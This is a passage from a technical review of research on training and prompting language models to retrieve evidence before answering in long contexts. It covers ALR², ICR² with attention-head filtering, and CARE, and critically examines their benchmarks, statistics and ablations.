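Prompting Command R to list facts before answering, without fine-tuning, raised its HotpotQA score from 45.9 to 53.3 but lowered its SQuAD score from 59.4 to 53.1. Li and colleagues attributed the drop to over-retrieval. The prompted model listed 7.5 sentences on average. HotpotQA questions need several sentences, but a SQuAD question needs only one, so most of the list was redundant for SQuAD and could mislead the model.

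Another of their prompts, modelled on Anthropic's advice to quote first, only partly supports the over-retrieval explanation. It produced just 2.2 sentences on average and scored 55.5 on SQuAD, which is above 53.1, as expected, but still below the 59.4 for answering directly. Quoting too much is therefore probably not the only cause. The model may also have quoted the wrong sentence or misquoted the right one, but Li and colleagues measured retrieval quality only on HotpotQA.

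The same problem may also appear in a recent test of prompting with much longer inputs. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) compared prompts that asked only for an answer with prompts that also asked for evidence, using single-fact questions and inputs of 800,000 to a million tokens. Asking for evidence lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by 6 to 19 points, depending on length, which is one to three of the 16 answers at each length. GPT-5 answered every question correctly with both prompts.

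### What the models retrieved

The Apple Remote example shows two ways a prompted model's retrieval can go wrong. Answering the question requires knowing that the remote was designed for a program called Front Row and that the keyboard function keys can also control Front Row. The untrained Command R listed the first fact correctly but left out the second, and instead listed the Siri Remote, a real device that came with a later Apple TV.

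Its answer, "Siri Remote", followed from the list, so a reader who compared only those two would find nothing wrong. Checking the list against the input would have exposed the invented claim, but detecting the missing fact requires measuring recall.

Li and colleagues measured both kinds of failure on HotpotQA. They counted a retrieved sentence as a hallucination if it matched no sentence in the input:

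hallucination rate = 1 − (matching sentences / all retrieved sentences).

The rate was 61.1% for the prompted model and 0.29% for ALR². Recall of the gold facts rose from 34.1% to 68.8%.

The 61.1% hallucination rate almost certainly overstates how often the prompted model made things up, because the definition counts faithful paraphrases as hallucinations. In one paraphrase from the Apple Remote list, the model wrote "The Apple Remote" where the gold sentence has "The device", and dropped the end of the sentence about compatible Macs. Its prompt asked it to retrieve the relevant sentences but didn't tell it to copy them exactly. The rate was about 67% at both 4,000 and 128,000 tokens, which looks more like habitual rewording than getting lost in a long text. Some of the sentences were invented, but the published figures don't show how many. If the recall measure also required matching text,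 rewording would have lowered the prompted model's recall too.

The figure for ALR² is easier to interpret. Even at 128,000 tokens, only 0.61% of the sentences it listed were not in the input. Its recall fell only slightly, from 69.5% at 4,000 tokens to 67.0% at 128,000. Li and colleagues don't report how many irrelevant sentences it listed alongside the gold ones, so it isn't clear whether training eliminated over-retrieval.

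Neither measure shows whether the answers depended on the listed facts, and the two sets of scores give some reason to doubt that they always did. If the recall figure is an average over questions, ALR² can have listed every gold fact for at most 69% of them. Yet it answered 77% correctly, so for at least 8% of the questions it gave the right answer with an incomplete list. Sometimes the missing fact won't have mattered. For example, one of the gold facts for the Apple Remote question only describes the device. In other cases the model may have used its memory or the documents, which it could still read. Li and colleagues didn't test whether altering the listed facts changed the answers, or measure closed-book accuracy.

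They exclude summarisation from their claims, because a summary may need all of a long text, and a short list of facts would leave most of it out. They also note that whole sentences are not always the right unit to retrieve. Whitecross and Rahimi later described ALR² as a precursor to their system, RecaLLM.

The results are also limited because Li and colleagues filled out their inputs with random passages, which are easy distractors. Jin and colleagues had found that Gemini 1.5 Pro performed well with random passages but lost accuracy when a search program supplied passages that looked relevant. Qiu and colleagues tested retrieve-then-generate fine-tuning against hard distractors in 2025, using a model a fifth the size of Command R.

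## ICR²: copying passages, citing their numbers and answering directly compared

Qiu and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh and Apple named retrieve-then-generate fine-tuning and compared it with direct answering on two benchmarks, LOFT and their own ICR². Copying the evidence first seemed to help a little when the other passages in the input were random, and made no difference when those passages looked relevant. The gains in the paper's abstract are larger because they come from combining the retrieval step with a technique that deletes most of the input before the model answers.

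### How ICR² fills the input

ICR² takes its questions and gold passages from *KILT* (Petroni, Piktus and colleagues, 2020), which links eleven datasets to a single copy of Wikipedia from August 2019, with 5.9 million articles. ICR² uses four of them. Natural Questions and FEVER have one gold passage per item in ICR², and HotpotQA has about two. The fourth, Wizard of Wikipedia, consists of conversations in which one speaker draws on a chosen Wikipedia sentence, and the model has to write the next reply.

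The distractors come from five search programs, or retrievers: BM25, DPR, Contriever, DrQA and BLINK. BM25 matches words, while DPR and Contriever compare texts by meaning. DrQA and BLINK return whole articles, which Qiu and colleagues cut into passages. They gave each program the question and its correct answer, which brings up passages close to both. They removed passages that contained the answer or overlapped with the gold passages, then pooled the rest and added the highest-ranked first until the input was full. For the question "Who was the 44th US president?", a typical distractor would name the 45th.

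An average ICR² input has 202 passages and about 21,000 tokens. The LOFT inputs in the same experiments are longer, with 207 to 276 passages and about 29,000 tokens. On HotpotQA, adding LOFT's random passages to the gold passages lowered Mistral-7B's score by 19 points, and adding ICR²'s distractors lowered it by 31. For GPT-4 Turbo, a much stronger model of the time, the drops were 9 and 18 points.

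That comparison uses different questions for each benchmark. In a more controlled test, Qiu and colleagues kept the ICR² questions and replaced random passages with retrieved ones in steps of 25%. Accuracy generally fell as the share of retrieved passages rose.

### Three versions of Mistral-7B

All three versions learned from the same 25,000 training examples: 7,500 each from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and 5,000 each from FEVER and Wizard of Wikipedia. The direct version learned to give only the answer, while the full-passage and passage-number versions learned to first write their evidence between RETRIEVAL tags. Training ran for at most two passes through the data, and the researchers kept the checkpoint that did best on a validation set.

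The training inputs were all built the same way as ICR²'s, so LOFT tests how well each version handles a different kind of input. Of LOFT's three tasks, only MuSiQue uses a dataset that none of the versions had trained on.

The table gives scores for Qiu and colleagues' three versions and for the original Mistral-7B, with and without the documents. The scores are exact match, except on Wizard of Wikipedia, where they measure word overlap with the reference reply.

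| Task | Original, no documents | Original, full input | Direct answer | Full passages | Passage numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOFT: Natural Questions | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| LOFT: HotpotQA | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| LOFT: MuSiQue | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| **LOFT average** | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| ICR²: Natural Questions | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
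| ICR²: HotpotQA | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| ICR²: FEVER | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| ICR²: Wizard of Wikipedia | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| **ICR² average** | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

Each task has 100 test cases, so a score near 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.05. Most of the differences between the three trained versions are smaller than that. Across LOFT, the full-passage version answered 176 of 300 questions correctly and the direct version 160. This 16-question lead is the same size as the gain from adding tags to the full passages, and just as uncertain. On the three ICR² tasks with exact-match scores, the direct version answered 219 questions correctly, the full-passage version 218 and the passage-number version 215.

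Fine-tuning itself made a much clearer difference on ICR², raising the average by about 10 points whichever format the model learned. Part of this gain is probably stylistic. On Wizard of Wikipedia, the original model scored 0.18 when given only the gold passage, and the trained versions scored higher than that. The original model also did no better with the documents than without them. So that score mostly reflects whether a reply sounds like the reference replies, and is weak evidence about retrieval.

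The passage-number version has the most uneven results. It has the best score on Natural Questions in both benchmarks, but on LOFT's HotpotQA it trails the direct version by 11 points and the full-passage version by 15. It might do worse there because it has no copied text to guide the second search, but MuSiQue questions also need several facts, and on those it scored slightly higher than the full-passage version. With so few questions, the HotpotQA gap may be due to chance.

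These results don't conflict with ALR²'s on random distractors. The 5-point lead on LOFT is close to ALR²'s advantage on inputs of similar length, and ALR²'s large gains came on longer inputs, which Qiu and colleagues did not test. Only one of the two studies tested hard distractors.

Copying might help less with hard distractors partly because the model copies the wrong passage more often. On Natural Questions, the full-passage version found the gold passage for 81% of the LOFT questions but only 58% of the ICR² questions. A wrong passage right next to the answer could harm the answer as much as a correct passage helps it.

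The 25,000 training examples may also have been too few, since reducing the training data hurt the marked formats more than direct answering. At 25,000, the three formats were level on ICR². The marked formats might have pulled ahead with more data, but nobody tested this, and catching up with direct answering doesn't mean they would have overtaken it.

The replication with Llama 3 8B covers Natural Questions and HotpotQA and does not test the version that cites passage numbers. On LOFT, the version that copies passages scored 0.84 on Natural Questions and 0.63 on HotpotQA, while the version that answers directly scored 0.80 and 0.60. On ICR², copying scored 0.51 and 0.57, and answering directly scored 0.51 and 0.52. Copying did at least as well in all four comparisons, but its total lead is 12 questions out of 400, with a standard error of about 13. This lead is in the same direction as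 the LOFT result for Mistral-7B and is just as uncertain.

### Filtering the input with attention heads

The larger gains come from retrieval-attention probing, which uses attention heads, the small components that carry information between tokens in a language model. For each token the model generates, every head gives each earlier token a weight that controls how much information the head takes from it. A model the size of Mistral-7B has about a thousand heads.

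Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, found that a few of these heads do most of the copying from the input. They hid a sentence in a long text, asked the model to repeat it, and checked whether each head's strongest weight fell on the token the model was writing. A head's retrieval score is the share of the hidden sentence's tokens for which it did. Only about 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1. When they switched off the top 50, every model they tested scored below 50 out of 100 at finding the sentence, whereas switching off random heads lowered scores much less. The models still wrote fluently, but one of them, asked for the best thing to do in San Francisco, recommended the Golden Gate Bridge when the text said to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park.

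Qiu and colleagues use such heads to choose passages. They take 100 validation questions whose gold passages they know, and for each head they list the *M* passages that it attends to most. The head's hit rate is the average, over these questions, of

gold passages among the *M* / all gold passages.

They keep the *Q* attention heads with the highest hit rates. For each new question, the program pools the top *M* passages from each of these heads, which leaves at most *Q* × *M* passages. It then builds a new prompt from only those passages, and the model answers from that prompt. In the direct version, the program reads the attention weights after a single output token, while in the full-passage version it reads them as the model copies its passages, and the model then starts again on the shorter input.

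The filter doesn't need written evidence, so it can be added to either version. The table compares Qiu and colleagues' averages with and without the filter. The last row shows a more ordinary alternative, in which a small separate program called TinyBERT ranks the passages by relevance and the original Mistral-7B reads the top 32.

| Model | LOFT, full input | LOFT, filtered | ICR², full input | ICR², filtered |
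|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Full passages | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Original, with TinyBERT | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.54 |

The paper's abstract reports that its best approach beat direct-answer fine-tuning by 15 points on LOFT and 2 on ICR². That approach, the full-passage version, used the filter, and the direct version did not. When both use the filter, the lead on LOFT shrinks to two questions out of 300. On ICR² it stays at 2 points, or six of the 300 questions with exact-match scores. Nearly all of the LOFT gain therefore comes from deleting passages, and a model that writes no evidence gets almost the full benefit from the filter.

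The results for Llama 3 are similar. With the filter, the version that answered directly scored 0.83 and 0.72 on the two LOFT tasks and 0.61 and 0.60 on the two ICR² tasks. It beat the unfiltered version that copied passages on three of the four tasks and trailed it by 0.01 on the other. Qiu and colleagues did not report results for Llama 3 when it both copied passages and used the filter.

The filtered scores are probably a little too high. Qiu and colleagues tried 12 settings for the full-passage version, with 2, 4 or 8 heads and 1, 2, 4 or 8 passages per head, and used different settings for different tasks. On six of the seven tasks, the headline score equals the best of the 12. The scores seem to come from the same 100 test cases, and taking the best of 12 noisy scores will produce an apparent gain even if the filter does nothing. When all tasks share one setting, the ICR² average ranges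 from 0.57 to 0.61, compared with 0.60 for no filter, and the LOFT average ranges from 0.57 to 0.67, compared with 0.59. So with a good shared setting, the filter still improves the LOFT average, but most of the gain on ICR² disappears. The direct version's filtered scores may be too high for the same reason, but there is no such breakdown for them.

Keeping more passages makes the filter less likely to drop the gold ones, but also less useful. With eight heads and eight passages each, the filter almost always keeps the gold passages, but it keeps up to 64 passages in total, and the LOFT average is 0.57, no better than without the filter.

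On LOFT, a model with no extra training did as well as the best combination of fine-tuning and filtering when TinyBERT, an off-the-shelf ranking program, filtered its passages. LOFT's random distractors are easy to rank low, so almost any filter will remove them. On ICR², the TinyBERT pipeline was 8 points behind the best combination, but the gap comes from HotpotQA and Wizard of Wikipedia, where fine-tuning in any format helped a lot. On Natural Questions and FEVER, it scored 0.62 and 0.91, against 0.63 and 0.92 for the best combination. Nobody tested TinyBERT as a filter for a fine-tuned model, which would have been the fairer comparison.

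The abstract also says that the best approach outperforms GPT-4 Turbo on most tasks, but in the paper's results it is ahead on three of the seven, level on two and behind on two. One of the three wins is on Wizard of Wikipedia, where the fine-tuned model, unlike GPT-4 Turbo, had learned the style of the replies.

Other researchers have also had success with filtering by attention. In *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) used a handful of examples from realistic tasks to choose the attention heads that most strongly linked the question to the relevant text. Selecting passages with these heads improved results by more than 10% over using the full input on two tests of multi-step reasoning, LongMemEval and CLIPPER. Filtering by attention also adds little time, because the second reading is short. For the direct version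 of Mistral-7B, it added 0.6 to 0.8 seconds to answers that took about 4.2 seconds.

Filtering has an advantage over a written retrieval step for grounding, because once passages are deleted, the model can answer only from the few that remain, the question or its memory. But the reader gets a list of perhaps 16 passages, with no indication of which one mattered.

### Which passages the models found

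The paper gives two very different sets of recall figures for the full-passage version with the filter. On FEVER, recall is 0.60 in one table and 0.97 in another. On MuSiQue, it is 0.39 and 1.00. According to the text, recall with the filter refers to the passages the heads select, which would mean both tables report the same measurement.

The detailed results for the 12 settings resolve most of the conflict. They list separately how often the heads selected the gold passages and how often the model then copied them. The lower figures almost exactly match the copying rates, and the higher ones match the selection rates just as closely. The table below labels Qiu and colleagues' figures accordingly.

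| Retrieval recall | LOFT: NQ | LOFT: HotpotQA | LOFT: MuSiQue | ICR²: NQ | ICR²: HotpotQA | ICR²: FEVER | ICR²: Wizard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage numbers written | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Passages copied, full input | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Passages copied, filtered input | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Passages selected by heads | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

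On this reading, retrieval among hard distractors fails mainly when the model copies passages, after the heads have filtered them. From 202 passages, the heads kept the gold one for 97% of the FEVER claims, along with at most 15 others if the setting was the one that matches the headline score. The model still often copied something else, and it copied the gold passage for only 60% of the claims. On LOFT's Natural Questions, where the other passages are random, it always or almost always copied the gold passage when the heads had selected it.

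The heads were also good at telling the gold passage from hard distractors. On the ICR² version of Natural Questions, they kept the gold passage 90% of the time, probably with a limit of four passages. TinyBERT kept it 61% of the time with eight passages and needed 32 to reach 89%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the heads belong to a model that had trained on 7,500 questions of this kind. Search programs also chose the distractors, so another program that ranks passages by relevance is likely to score them highly too.

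Qiu and colleagues report a strong correlation between recall and accuracy, which roughly holds on LOFT. On ICR², however, the version that cites passage numbers had slightly higher recall on average than the version that copies full passages (0.64 against 0.61), but slightly lower accuracy.

The paper doesn't measure copy accuracy, but it scores copied passages by exact match, so a passage with one wrong word may count as not found. Citing a passage's number avoids this kind of error, which may be why citing numbers has higher recall on three of the four ICR² tasks.

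Qiu and colleagues found that after every kind of fine-tuning, the model had more heads that attended to gold passages, and higher peak hit rates, than the original. Training it to copy passages produced the highest peaks. Training it to write passage numbers added fewer heads, and the researchers suggest that a number alone may contain too little information for the model to learn retrieval well.

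Some of this may result from how hit rates are measured. A model can hardly copy a passage without attending to it, so if the hit rates cover the tokens of the copied passage, as they do in the filter, a model that copies will automatically have high hit rates. For the direct version, they can cover only the start of the answer. Its heads did far worse on FEVER than those of the full-passage version, yet it judged 90% of the claims correctly. Either it used the gold passage in a way that hit rates don't detect, or it didn't need the passage.

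Qiu and colleagues also tried to build the selection into the model by adding a component they call a retrieval head, although it is not an attention head. It turns the question and each passage into vectors, scores each passage's relevance to the question, and passes only the top *K* passages to the part that writes the answer. Ordinary training can't work backwards through a yes-or-no choice like this, so they used the Gumbel-TopK trick, a known workaround that adds random noise to the scores.

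The passage-selecting component worked poorly. Its best variant, trained on both the answers and the gold passages, averaged 0.53 on ICR², better than the original model's 0.49 but well below the 0.60 of plain fine-tuning. On LOFT it averaged 0.12, less than half of what the original model scored with no documents, and its recall was 1%. What the component learned about choosing between ICR² passages did not carry over to random ones, and a model answers worse with only wrong passages than with none.

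A more recent method trains the model's existing attention heads without adding a component. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, had a model answer ordinary chat requests twice, once normally and once with its retrieval heads switched off. They then trained it to prefer the normal answers. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 46.4 to 48.7 on HELMET at 128,000 tokens, although the training requests averaged only 64 tokens. Switching off random heads instead gave 47.0, so most of the gain seems to come from the retrieval heads. The score for answering with citations rose by 70%, but only from 3.1 to 5.3 out of 100. Qwen3 8B gained 0.9 points at the same length, slightly less than it gained with random heads switched off. Better retrieval heads seem to help even when the model doesn't write out evidence before answering, but the effect so far is small.

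### Whether the answers came from the copied passages

Qiu and colleagues tested whether the model still used the documents after copying from them. They let the full-passage version copy its passages as usual, then blocked its attention to the original documents while it wrote the answer. In the notation used earlier, the answer then comes from p(*y* | *q*, *z*) instead of p(*y* | *q*, *c*, *z*).

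| ICR² task | Score, normal | Score, blocked | Recall, normal | Recall, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| FEVER | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.46 |

The scores hardly changed, which is good evidence that the model doesn't need to go back to the documents once it has copied from them. The training objective doesn't require this, so it is a finding about what the model learned. A system could also drop the long input at that point and write the rest of its answer with less compute.

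Qiu and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to answer largely from the retrieved passages, but their test doesn't establish this. It removes the documents and leaves both the copied passage and the model's memory in place, so a model that ignored the passage and answered from memory would also pass. Blocking the copied passage and leaving the documents would show whether the copy was needed, but only changing the passage can show whether the answer would change with it.

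The block may also let through information from other passages. Before answering, the model processes the question and the copied passage with the whole input in view, so the internal states for those tokens can carry that information even when direct attention to the documents is blocked. Preventing this would require running the model afresh on a prompt containing only the question and the copied text.

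Recall differs by up to 3 points between the two runs. It should be identical, because the model copies its passages before the block begins and always takes the most likely token. Something else must have varied between the runs, and the paper doesn't say what. The differences are small, but they are as large as several of the gaps between formats.

FEVER gives the clearest sign that a right answer doesn't require the right passage. The full-passage version judged 91% of the claims correctly and copied the gold passage for 64%. Even if it was right every time it had the gold passage,

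share right without the gold passage ≥ 0.91 − 0.64 = 0.27.

The model did not copy the gold passage for 36 claims, and it got at least 27 of them (75%) right, close to the 73% that the original Mistral-7B got right with no documents. Some of the 27 may be miscounted copies. But the version that cites passage numbers can't miscopy a passage, and it still got at least 20% of all claims right (0.89 − 0.69) without citing the gold passage. In the blocked run, the model got at least 25% right without having copied the gold passage or being able to look back at it.

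In one variant, Qiu and colleagues trained the retrieval component only on the answers, without labels showing which passages were gold. Its recall on FEVER was 0.00, so the part of the model that wrote the answer received no gold passages. The model still judged 82% of the claims correctly. On Natural Questions, where recall was also zero, it scored 28%.

A model can get a FEVER claim right without its gold passage in several ways. ICR² asks only for true or false, so guessing gets about half right. The model may also already know the fact, as the 73% suggests. And the wording of the claim can reveal the verdict. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, found that models trained on the claims alone were competitive with the best ones that also used the evidence. For the true-or-false version, *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*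 (2020) reports 79% accuracy from the claim alone and 92% with the evidence. A model fine-tuned on 5,000 FEVER claims could easily learn the same cues.

The remaining explanation is more favourable to the model, which may have copied a different passage that also settles the claim. Many facts appear on more than one Wikipedia page. When Petroni and colleagues asked annotators to look for further evidence for Natural Questions, the average number of pages that could answer a question rose from 1 to 1.57, and they treat several sets of evidence for a FEVER claim as equally valid. In ICR², the rule against passages containing the answer should remove most such duplicates for Natural Questions, but it can't for FEVER, where the answer is only a verdict. A passage that proves the claim doesn't contain the word "true", so it stays in and counts as a distractor. Such passages are more likely to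 turn up because the search programs were designed to find text close to the claim.

Some of the answers in the 27% may rest on good evidence that nobody had marked as gold, so the figure doesn't measure ungrounded answers. Finding out how many do would require reading the copied passages, which Qiu and colleagues don't report doing. On Natural Questions, where duplicates are rarer and guessing almost never works, the same subtraction gives only 2%. Even there, the other answers may not have depended on the passages, because the original model could answer 49% of the questions from memory.

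## CARE: marked quotations inside the model's reasoning

In the ALR² and ICR² experiments, the model finishes retrieving before it starts on the answer. CARE, which Wang and colleagues published in September 2025, puts the retrieval step inside the model's written reasoning instead. The name stands for context-aware retrieval-enhanced reasoning. The model can quote a passage, draw a conclusion from it, and use that conclusion to decide what to quote next. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are two stretches of reasoning, the second quotation comes from

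p(*z*₂ | *q*, *c*, *r*₁, *z*₁, *r*₂),

so it can depend on anything the model has worked out so far.

The Hugging Face download page for *Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct-CARE*, the largest of the trained models, gives a sample output answering whether $15 was a reasonable price for a cinema ticket. The model quotes the price, then the cinema's ranges for regular screenings ($10 to $12) and special releases ($13 to $16). It infers that a popular new superhero film probably counts as a special release and answers yes. Both quotations are genuine and relevant, but the answer depends on the model's guess about the type of screening.

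### How the examples were made

Wang and colleagues first had DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing, answer HotpotQA questions from the accompanying documents. They prompted it to say what information it needed before each step that drew on the documents, which left natural places for quotations. They kept only the reasoning that led to the correct answer.

A second model, DeepSeek-V3, then received the question, the reasoning and the gold sentences. It had to insert every gold sentence into the reasoning unchanged, usually just before the conclusion that depended on it. The researchers discarded any output with a gold sentence missing and put RETRIEVAL tags around the inserted text. This left 7,739 examples for SFT.

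The CARE paper acknowledges that DeepSeek-R1 may have remembered some of its correct answers. Inserting the gold sentences was meant partly to tie the reasoning to the documents, but it can't change how DeepSeek-R1 reached its answer.

### A reward for genuine quotations

The RL stage begins with DROP, a set of questions about short texts that often require counting or arithmetic, and gradually moves to MS MARCO, which has longer inputs and longer answers. The chance of drawing a question from DROP falls in a straight line from 100% to zero over 350 training steps. For each question the model writes five outputs, and GRPO compares their rewards:

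*R* = 0.7 *R*_accuracy + 0.1 *R*_format + 0.2 *R*_retrieval.

The accuracy reward is the F1 score of the answer. The format reward requires the tags for reasoning and retrieval. The retrieval reward requires only that the RETRIEVAL tags appear and that all the text between them occurs in the input.

The table shows five invented outputs for the Sydney Opera House question and assumes that the format and retrieval rewards are all-or-nothing. In one output, the model quotes a sentence about the tiles on the building's roof, says that the architect was Danish, and answers "Copenhagen". The last column is the push *A* from the earlier GRPO formula.

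| What the model quotes | Answer | Accuracy | Format | Retrieval | Total | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages 112 and 287 | Copenhagen | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | +0.93 |
| A sentence about roof tiles | Copenhagen | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | +0.93 |
| Passages 112 and 287, one word wrong | Copenhagen | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 | +0.16 |
| Nothing | Copenhagen | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | −0.23 |
| Passages 112 and 301 | Aalborg | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −1.79 |

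The irrelevant quotation gets the full score, so training reinforces it as much as the two relevant ones. A relevant quotation with one wrong word would score lower.

The reward could still indirectly encourage relevant quotations. If quoting the right passage makes a right answer more likely, outputs with relevant quotations will earn the accuracy reward more often. This effect is weak when the model has already memorized the answer. It should be stronger on DROP, since a model is unlikely to have memorized the sum of the figures in one particular text.

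### Results on ordinary documents

Wang and colleagues trained three models and tested them on four question sets from LongBench, the predecessor of LongBench v2, using F1 scores. Each MultiFieldQA question is about a single document, while questions in the other three sets require facts from several passages.

| Test set | Llama 3.1 8B, original | Llama 3.1 8B, CARE | Qwen2.5 7B, original | Qwen2.5 7B, CARE | Qwen2.5 14B, original | Qwen2.5 14B, CARE |
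|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiFieldQA | 45.57 | 49.94 | 46.94 | 48.11 | 47.58 | 48.81 |
| HotpotQA | 54.64 | 63.09 | 58.47 | 63.45 | 61.94 | 67.75 |
| 2WikiMQA | 45.87 | 75.29 | 46.96 | 70.11 | 59.05 | 78.68 |
| MuSiQue | 32.08 | 51.00 | 30.78 | 45.57 | 37.99 | 51.27 |
| Average | 44.54 | 59.83 | 45.79 | 56.81 | 51.64 | 61.63 |

The average gains are 10 to 15 points and come mostly from questions that need several facts. On MultiFieldQA they are only 1 to 4 points. However, the original models wrote out very little reasoning. The two smaller ones averaged 6 to 25 tokens per question, while their CARE versions averaged 560 to 942. The table therefore compares short answers with several hundred tokens of trained reasoning, and the quotations are only one part of that difference.

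The other baselines aren't very useful comparisons, because they were designed for web search. ReSearch and R1-Searcher were trained with RL to search the web while they reason, and CRAG adds online search to ordinary RAG. R1-Searcher scored about 28 on MultiFieldQA with either base model, far below the untrained models, so it is easy to beat there. But R1-Searcher and ReSearch both did slightly better than CARE on MuSiQue with Qwen2.5 7B. The study doesn't compare CARE with a model fine-tuned to answer directly, which was the main comparison for ALR² and ICR².

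### How good the quotations were

Wang and colleagues compared the quotations with HotpotQA's gold sentences using BLEU, which counts shared runs of words, and ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. With Qwen2.5 7B, BLEU rose from 8.5 out of 100 after SFT to 16.9 for the full system, and ROUGE-L rose from 0.14 out of 1 to 0.29.

These scores suggest that RL improved the choice of quotations, but they measure it only indirectly, because a passage that proves the same point in other words scores low. One printed example asks for the population of the city that contains Yau Ma Tei North, a district of Hong Kong. The annotated sentence gives 7.2 million. The model quoted a census estimate of 7,413,070 for 2021, three years after HotpotQA came out. If that quotation is genuine, the model was given a newer version of the article, and a relevant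 sentence shared little wording with the annotated one.

The paper doesn't report recall or copy accuracy, although a program checked copying throughout the RL stage. It also gives no overlap scores for a model trained with RL but without the retrieval reward, so it doesn't show that this reward caused the improvement in the quotations.

### What each stage added

An ablation with Qwen2.5 7B adds the parts of the training one at a time. Its average score includes a fifth test, CofCA, whose documents describe things that aren't true.

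| Training | MultiFieldQA | HotpotQA | 2WikiMQA | MuSiQue | CofCA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.64 | 58.47 | 46.96 | 30.78 | 58.38 | 48.25 |
| SFT | 42.24 | 47.08 | 61.51 | 33.82 | 59.21 | 48.77 |
| SFT, RL without retrieval reward | 37.66 | 62.59 | 70.57 | 43.85 | 57.26 | 54.39 |
| SFT, RL with retrieval reward | 38.33 | 64.10 | 70.69 | 47.49 | 60.60 | 56.24 |
| The same, moving from DROP to MS MARCO | 48.11 | 63.45 | 70.11 | 45.57 | 64.56 | 58.36 |

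The retrieval reward accounts for the increase from 54.39 to 56.24. Both models started from the same SFT model and went through GRPO without the move to MS MARCO, so the 1.85-point difference nearly isolates the effect of the retrieval reward. But the models also differ in their format reward, because the one without the retrieval reward used the reward from DeepSeek-R1's training, which doesn't require RETRIEVAL tags.

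CARE improved this model's score by 10.11 points in total. RL without the retrieval reward, which gave the model no reward for quoting, contributed 5.62 of those points, or 56%. The move to MS MARCO contributed 21%, the retrieval reward 18%, and SFT 5%.

A gain of 1.85 points is also small for tests of this size. LongBench has at most 200 questions per set, which gives each score a standard error of about 3 points. The paper reports a single score per version. The reward raised scores on all five sets, but by only 0.12 points on 2WikiMQA and 0.67 on MultiFieldQA.

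None of the five versions isolates the effect of the tags or the quotations. The model without the retrieval reward had already been trained on the 7,739 tagged examples, and it may have kept quoting throughout RL. The ablation therefore tests whether rewarding genuine quotations helps a model already trained to quote. Testing the quotations themselves would require another version, trained on DeepSeek-R1's original reasoning without the inserted sentences and then given the same RL.

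Wang and colleagues attribute the gain from the last step to curriculum learning, meaning the progression from easy to hard questions. But the version without a curriculum was not trained on MS MARCO, so the gain may come from the extra data rather than the order. On the four ordinary sets, the whole gain is on MultiFieldQA, where the score had dropped after SFT and again after RL on DROP. Learning to write longer answers could explain that recovery.

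### Documents that disagree with memory

Suppose that on an ordinary test a model answers a share *d* of the questions from the documents, always correctly, and the rest from memory, with a probability *m* of being right. Its accuracy is

*d* + (1 − *d*) × *m*.

With *d* = 0.6 and *m* = 0.5, the model scores 0.80. Training that raises *d* to 0.7 brings the score to 0.85, and training that instead raises *m* to 0.6 brings it to 0.84. These scores are nearly the same, although only the first model uses the documents more. If the facts in the documents are replaced with false ones, and an answer counts as right only if it agrees with the documents, memory no longer helps. Accuracy then equals *d*, which is 0.7 for the first model and 0.6 for the second. A counterfactual test therefore measures dependence on the documents more directly than ordinary accuracy does.

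Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, used this logic in its simplest form. They took a passage saying that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917, changed "Germany" to "Taiwan", and asked the same question as before: who did the US fight in World War I? They used only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, and then calculated

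memorization ratio = original answers / (original answers + substitute answers).

A model that still answers "Germany" has ignored the passage. Models of the time often did this. One trained on a set of news questions gave the original answer up to 75% of the time. This rate rose with model size, from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

For *CofCA*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) had a language model replace the names and other key phrases in 300 Wikipedia passages. They then translated the text into Chinese and back to change its wording. For each passage, a model wrote three new questions, which need two, three and four facts, and people checked the results. One question asks which position a certain coach of the Chinese national basketball team played. The coach is an invented person called Alice Brown.

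CofCA's questions are new, so the model usually can't rely on a remembered answer. It therefore seldom has to choose between its memory and the document, as it would if one gave "Germany" and the other "Taiwan". The inputs also average only about 38 sentences, which makes CofCA a weak test of finding evidence in a long text.

CARE raised the CofCA score of every model, from 48.14 to 61.83 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 58.38 to 64.56 for Qwen2.5 7B, and from 64.40 to 67.75 for Qwen2.5 14B. The web-search baselines all did worse than the original models, as expected, since the true facts on the web contradict the document. The ablation is more informative because it reports each stage's effect on CofCA separately from its effect on the four ordinary sets.

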